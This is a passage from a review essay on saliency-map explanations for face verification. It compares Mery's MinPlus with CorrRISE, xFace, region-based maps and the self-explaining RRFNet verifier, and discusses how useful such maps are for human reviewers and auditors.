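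In their July 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on face identification, which means finding a person in a database. On the IJB-C collection, MinPlus had the lowest insertion score of six methods when the correct person had to be ranked first (54.80, against 59.50 for LIME and 64.81 for CorrRISE). Mery did not design MinPlus for this task, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt the code.

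Another of their results bears on Mery's stability argument. CorrRISE draws its masks at random, yet it had a deletion score of 24.76 on LFW with only 100 masks, compared with 23.37 with 1,000. Both are clearly better than MinPlus. These scores are averages over a whole test set, so two runs on the same photo could still produce different maps, which was Mery's complaint. But a random method can evidently rank pixels well on average without thousands of calls per map.

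### Does the map depend on the network?

Face recognition software usually crops and aligns photos so that the face is in the middle, so any map that highlights the middle will seem to have found the eyes, nose and mouth. Because of this concern, Lu and colleagues tested CorrRISE with a sanity check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for saliency maps. They replaced the trained values in the face network with random ones and computed the maps again. The randomised network could not recognise anyone, so a map that still looked sensible would have to come from the method or the photo. The CorrRISE maps turned into nonsense, which meant the method passed the check.

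Mery's second paper reports no such check. One would be useful because MinPlus smooths the map into broad blobs, and its final scaling would produce a bright red peak even for a random network. Mery's code makes it easy to test whether that peak would land on the face. The Lausanne scores are some evidence that the maps depend on the network, since a map unrelated to it would be unlikely to beat RISE so consistently on deletion. They would be stronger evidence if the comparisons had included a plain blob in the centre of the image as a baseline.

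Knoche and Rigoll used a different test, in which they knew part of the right answer in advance. They copied a region of one face, such as the eyes, onto the same place in the other photo, so the images matched exactly there. In three examples, xFace marked the copied region as similar and the rest as dissimilar, though the effect was weaker when they copied one eye and the mouth.

Doh and colleagues repeated this with their own maps of whole facial features. The copied areas mostly turned from dissimilar to similar, but some untouched areas, including an eye and a cheek, also changed. They suggest that networks process a face as a whole, so a change in one place affects how they process the rest. If so, this limits how accurate any map of separate regions can be, including those from MinPlus.

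### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests of face recognition maps tend to leave out Mery's, but they show that results depend heavily on how the test is designed. Ozturk and colleagues compared their own method with xFace and two others, using similarity-based insertion and deletion scores. xFace came closest to theirs but needed 2,260 passes through the network for each map, and in some cases its scores fell to chance level. They regard this as a weakness of perturbation methods in general. Zhang and Günther included CorrRISE and FGGB in their face recognition experiments, but not xFace or MinPlus.

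In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues asked whether a map finds the regions that identify a person in every photo, not just in one pair. They averaged the maps for each person, covered the top 1% of pixels in all of that person's photos, and measured recognition accuracy on seven networks. With nothing covered, accuracy on LFW was between 95% and 98%. Covering the regions picked by CorrRISE lowered the average only to 95.4%, while covering those picked by Grad-CAM++ lowered it to 62.2%.

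Grad-CAM++ had been one of the two worst methods in the CorrRISE test. The comparison by Borsukiewicz and colleagues favours Grad-CAM++ somewhat, because they tuned the gradient methods but ran CorrRISE with its published settings. Even so, a method that does well on single pairs can do badly on a person's photos as a group. MinPlus also explains one pair at a time, so it might have the same weakness.

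### The colour of the mask

Two groups tried covering parts of the face with different colours or with noise, and they disagree about which covering stands out. Knoche and Rigoll found that black patches gave the weakest map, while grey, white and noisy patches differed only marginally from one another. Doh and colleagues found that noise stood out instead.

The two findings may be compatible. Doh and colleagues scaled the contributions of the facial regions to a fixed total, which would hide any overall weakening of a map if its pattern stayed the same. They also used different networks and covered whole features instead of small squares. Both groups judged by eye from a few photos, and neither found that the colour changed the map drastically.

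The colour used to cover pixels also seems to matter little when scoring maps. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues covered the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM++ with black, white, random or average values, accuracy on LFW was about 77% each time. Blurring the pixels barely changed accuracy, which stayed at 96.6%. This supports Zhang and Günther's point that blurring leaves much of the information in place.

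Patch size had a much stronger effect than colour in Knoche and Rigoll's study. Patches of 7 pixels picked out small areas that were invisible in the map made with 28-pixel patches, so xFace averages over three sizes. MinPlus uses circles of a single width, $\sigma$, so varying $\sigma$ would be a better test of how much a map depends on the settings than varying the colour.

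## Do the maps make face verification interpretable or accountable?

Mery concludes that MinPlus maps are "stable and interpretable to humans". They are stable, but he bases the claim that people can interpret them on his own reading of the maps, and his paper reports no user study. He makes no explicit argument about accountability, but he suggests that the method could be used to evaluate commercial systems, which could help make them accountable.

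MinPlus maps are clearly interpretable in the weak sense that a viewer can see which parts of the face are red. It is harder to show that the viewer then forms correct beliefs about the system or makes better decisions, and doing so requires experiments with people.

### Do heat maps help people compare faces?

*Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023) reports one such experiment, in which 21 graduate students decided whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Software had added masks and sunglasses to the faces. Each student judged 15 pairs without help and 15 with each of three kinds of visual explanation.

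Without help, the students were right 54.60% of the time, barely better than chance (53.33%). Heat maps from a conventional face network raised this to 69.84%, and heat maps from a network that processes both photos together raised it to 73.97%. A diagram of how patches of the two faces correspond raised it the most, to 75.24%. That is about 8 of 15 pairs without help and 10 or 11 with an explanation.

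This result is encouraging for heat maps in general, but it may not carry over to MinPlus. The maps were computed from the networks' internals, and the experiment had no condition in which students saw only the network's score or verdict. A heat map can reveal the verdict because the map may look faint or scattered when two faces have little in common, and a student can then answer "different" without learning anything about how the network reached its verdict. MinPlus would reveal less, because its final scaling puts a bright peak on every map. The students also seem to have seen different pairs in each condition, so part of the gain could come from easier pairs.

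Results from other tasks are mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that saliency maps can help people detect biased models. In image classification, maps helped in one study, while in another they helped or harmed depending on how accurate the AI was. In a further study, participants could not tell from some maps whether a model had used the content of an image or its caption. This is worrying for auditing, because an auditor would use a map to find out what the model relies on.

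People also tend to go along with a machine's answer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which participants compared faces shown with labels from a fictitious algorithm. When the label was wrong, their accuracy fell, even if they had been told to ignore the labels. The experiment used no heat maps, so it's unclear whether a map beside a wrong match would make people more suspicious or more trusting.

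In *Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability*, Bousnina, Ascenso and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure for having people assess explanations of this kind. Applying it to MinPlus would at least test Mery's claim with people other than Mery.

### Named regions instead of pixels

Doh and colleagues object that pixel-level maps, including those of Mery and Morris, can be hard for human analysts to read. A red blob beside the nose might mark the nose, the cheek or a shadow. They therefore rebuilt the single and greedy removal methods around 13 named regions, such as the right eye and the left side of the mouth. Google's Mediapipe software locates the regions in each photo. Regions that support the match appear in orange and those that count against it in purple, next to a chart with a number for each region.

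This is easier to read, but it introduces new choices. Hiding a large region tends to change the score more simply because it covers more of the image, so Doh and colleagues weight each region by the inverse of its area in each photo and multiply the two weights. A region a quarter the size of another in both photos therefore counts 16 times as much for the same drop in score. If the effect of hiding a region grew in proportion to its area, a factor of 4 would be enough to correct for size.

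They also used 200 photos to rank the regions by overall importance to each of two networks, and kept the top eight. They had left hair and ears out of the named regions because they assumed these mattered little. But the top region for both networks was "B", apparently the background, which would include any hair and ears in the picture. The region's size may partly explain its rank, but an auditor would want to investigate.

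A follow-up, *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 61 people. Of these, 78% preferred the named regions and 12% preferred a LIME heat map, though the breakdown by profession implies about 18% for LIME. People who preferred the regions found them closer to how they compare faces themselves. One person who preferred LIME didn't want an AI's methods translated into human-friendly terms if the result was less accurate. Another respondent understood which regions the chart showed as similar, but not where one region's value of 64% came from.

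The survey measured participants' preferences and didn't require them to judge a match or predict what the network would do. It also didn't include MinPlus. Doh and colleagues recruited through an author's Instagram account, a Reddit group and university mailing lists, and they acknowledge a possible "bubble" effect.

The objection about accuracy has some merit, because the new version multiplies each region's effect by a weight based on its overall rank. With the 30-region layout that respondents liked best, the top-ranked region gets a weight of 30 and the lowest a weight of 1. If a sticker on the cheek decides one match, but cheeks rarely matter to this network, the sticker's effect could almost disappear from the explanation, even though an investigator of that match needs to see it.

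MinPlus has no such weighting and doesn't assume that a network divides faces into the parts that people name. A user who wanted results for named parts could compute the map first and then average it within each region, without calling the model again.

### Mery's principles of 2019

Three years before the two papers on explanation, Mery wrote about the ethics of face analysis. He showed how much people can do with free software and pretrained networks. Starting from a single face, his programs found a volleyball player in 170 photos of a public Flickr collection. In a family's albums, they found the woman who appeared most often with a particular young man, and the photos showed the couple at different times in their lives. He argued that anyone with some computer skills can use or misuse this technology.

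He proposed five principles for using and teaching it:

- The technology has to respect people's human and civil rights, among them privacy and freedom from discrimination.
- Where a case needs human judgement, the technology must not make the decision alone.
- Its developers and users must build and implement it as a trustworthy system.
- Before anyone puts it into operation, its strengths and weaknesses need rigorous testing, including how often it recognises people correctly and how often it produces false matches.
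- It must be lawful, meaning that rules govern how its users capture, process, analyse and store images, and that the individuals concerned accept this.

None of these principles explicitly requires an explanation of individual decisions. A saliency map could support the second principle by giving a human reviewer something to examine besides a score. It can't replace the fourth, because measuring a false matching rate requires testing many pairs whose true identities are known. Mery ended by calling for a deeper understanding of the ethical impact of these systems, in order to regulate and audit them.

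### What an auditor could do with a map

Accountability means someone must justify a system's decisions and correct its mistakes. MinPlus can help with this only if the system returns a numerical score, since hiding one small part of a face image rarely reverses a yes-or-no decision.

Random masks hide much more of the face at once, so they reverse decisions more often. If a system returns "match" for 70% of the masks that leave the left eye visible, but for only 40% of those that leave a certain patch of cheek visible, the auditor can conclude, without seeing a score, that the eye matters more. RISE could therefore produce a graded map from yes-or-no outputs, though it would require many calls and the map would contain some randomness.

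Even a commercial product that gives scores may cause a problem that a bare network doesn't, because it normally has to find a face in the photo before it compares anything. Given a black image with only a nose visible, it may report that there is no face and return no score. The two aggregation maps, which make up half of MinPlus, would then be largely empty. An auditor could still use the removal maps, but would lose the benefit of combining both strategies.

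If a complete map is bright around the eyes, it shows the auditor that the score was sensitive to changes there. The map would look the same whether the network responded to the shape of the eyes, glasses frames or a shadow. To find out which, the auditor would have to edit the photo, for example by removing only the glasses, and run the comparison again.

The map also doesn't show whether the decision was right. Two people with similar eyes could produce a false match and a map that looks sensible. Ozturk and colleagues warn that explanations computed after the decision can mislead because heat maps often look similar for correct and incorrect predictions.

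The maps can help an auditor find faults to investigate. If the peak repeatedly falls on the background or on a face mask, the auditor has a specific suspicion to test on many more pairs. A normal-looking map is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Explaining a rejection

Suppose an automatic gate wrongly rejects a traveller, with a score of 0.05. The traveller wants to know what made the two photos look different. The MinPlus map would instead highlight the part of the face that raised the score most.

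Lu and colleagues object that the explanation of a rejection should show the regions where the two faces differ. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* leaves MinPlus out of its test of dissimilarity maps because MinPlus doesn't produce any.

Displaying the negative values of the single removal map separately could partly answer this objection, but the resulting map might not be very good. In the same test, the two black-box methods that produce dissimilarity maps had deletion scores of 75.53 (xFace) and 81.36 (CorrRISE) on LFW, where lower is better. Two methods that use the network's gradients scored 49.72 and 44.03. The insertion scores were much closer together, between 89.81 and 93.44.

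One reason may be that hiding parts of a face is a poor way to study a rejection. If two faces differ a little everywhere, covering the nose doesn't make the rest more alike, and the score may hardly move. An auditor would learn more by copying the nose from the reference photo onto the probe, measuring how far the score rises, and repeating this for the other features.

Knoche and Rigoll, and later Doh and colleagues, made such composite images to check their own maps, and Doh and colleagues saw the score go up. The same procedure could produce explanations such as "with a matching nose, the score would have been 0.2 higher." It requires only access to the black box, but it works best when both faces are in a similar pose, and visible seams might affect the result.

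### A verifier with the explanation built in

Ozturk and colleagues propose avoiding after-the-fact explanation. They list Mery and Morris's paper among the methods that analyse a black box after it has produced its output, and argue that nobody has a reliable way to check whether such explanations are faithful. Their alternative, RRFNet, is a verifier whose score is a sum of similarities between small patches.

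RRFNet cuts each face into $K$ overlapping patches and computes an embedding for each one without seeing the rest of the face. The embedding of the whole face is the average of these. If $f_i^A$ is the embedding of patch $i$ in photo $A$, and $f_j^B$ that of patch $j$ in photo $B$, the comparison score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_i^A \cdot f_j^B}{\left\lVert \sum_i f_i^A \right\rVert \left\lVert \sum_j f_j^B \right\rVert}.$$

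The denominator is the same for every pair of patches, so each pair has a definite share of the score and the shares add up exactly to the score. RRFNet-28 uses 33 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 1,089 pairs, and RRFNet-56 uses five patches of 56 by 56 pixels, which makes 25 pairs.

The network's narrow view reduced its accuracy little, if at all. The best version of RRFNet-56 averaged 95.69% over seven collections of face pairs, compared with 95.09% for an ArcFace network trained on the same data. The best RRFNet-28 reached 95.20%. RRFNet-56 had its largest advantage on a collection with varying facial hair (96.52% against 93.70%).

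Ozturk and colleagues' comparison of explanations included xFace but not Mery's maps. On LFW, the similarity-based scores, which run from 0 to 1, were:

| Verifier and map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, random map | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 |
| ArcFace, xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 61 |
| xCos | 0.647 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| RRFNet-28 | 0.822 | 0.199 | 0.29 |
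| RRFNet-56 | 0.819 | 0.223 | 0.21 |

The difference in speed is clear. The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret, because xFace was explaining ArcFace while RRFNet was explaining itself. If a network's score drops quickly when any pixels are removed, even a mediocre map will get a good deletion score. The comparison doesn't include a random map for RRFNet or xFace applied to RRFNet, either of which would have separated the effect of the map from the effect of the network.

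RRFNet's built-in explanation is also limited because a deep network still produces each patch's embedding. The sum shows how much a patch around the mouth contributed, but not what the network recognised in it. A patch's closest match is also often at a different position in the other photo. In LFW photos of the same person, only 46.2% of patches were most similar to the patch at the same position, and the figure was 20.3% on a collection that pairs frontal with profile views. Some of the other best matches may be overlapping neighbours, but "the noses matched" would still often oversimplify what RRFNet computes.

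For a buyer choosing a new system, these drawbacks are modest, and RRFNet looks like a better basis for an explanation than a map computed from outside. But it doesn't help someone who has to examine a system already in use. RRFNet must be trained from scratch, which took 81 hours for RRFNet-28 on four graphics processors, against 17 for ArcFace. Lu and colleagues consider self-explaining verifiers in general unfeasible for systems that third parties have already deployed. Replacing the network would also mean computing a new embedding for every enrolled photo, and the new system's explanations would not explain why the old one had accepted or rejected anyone. Mery's methods can be applied to the old system as it stands, provided it returns a score.
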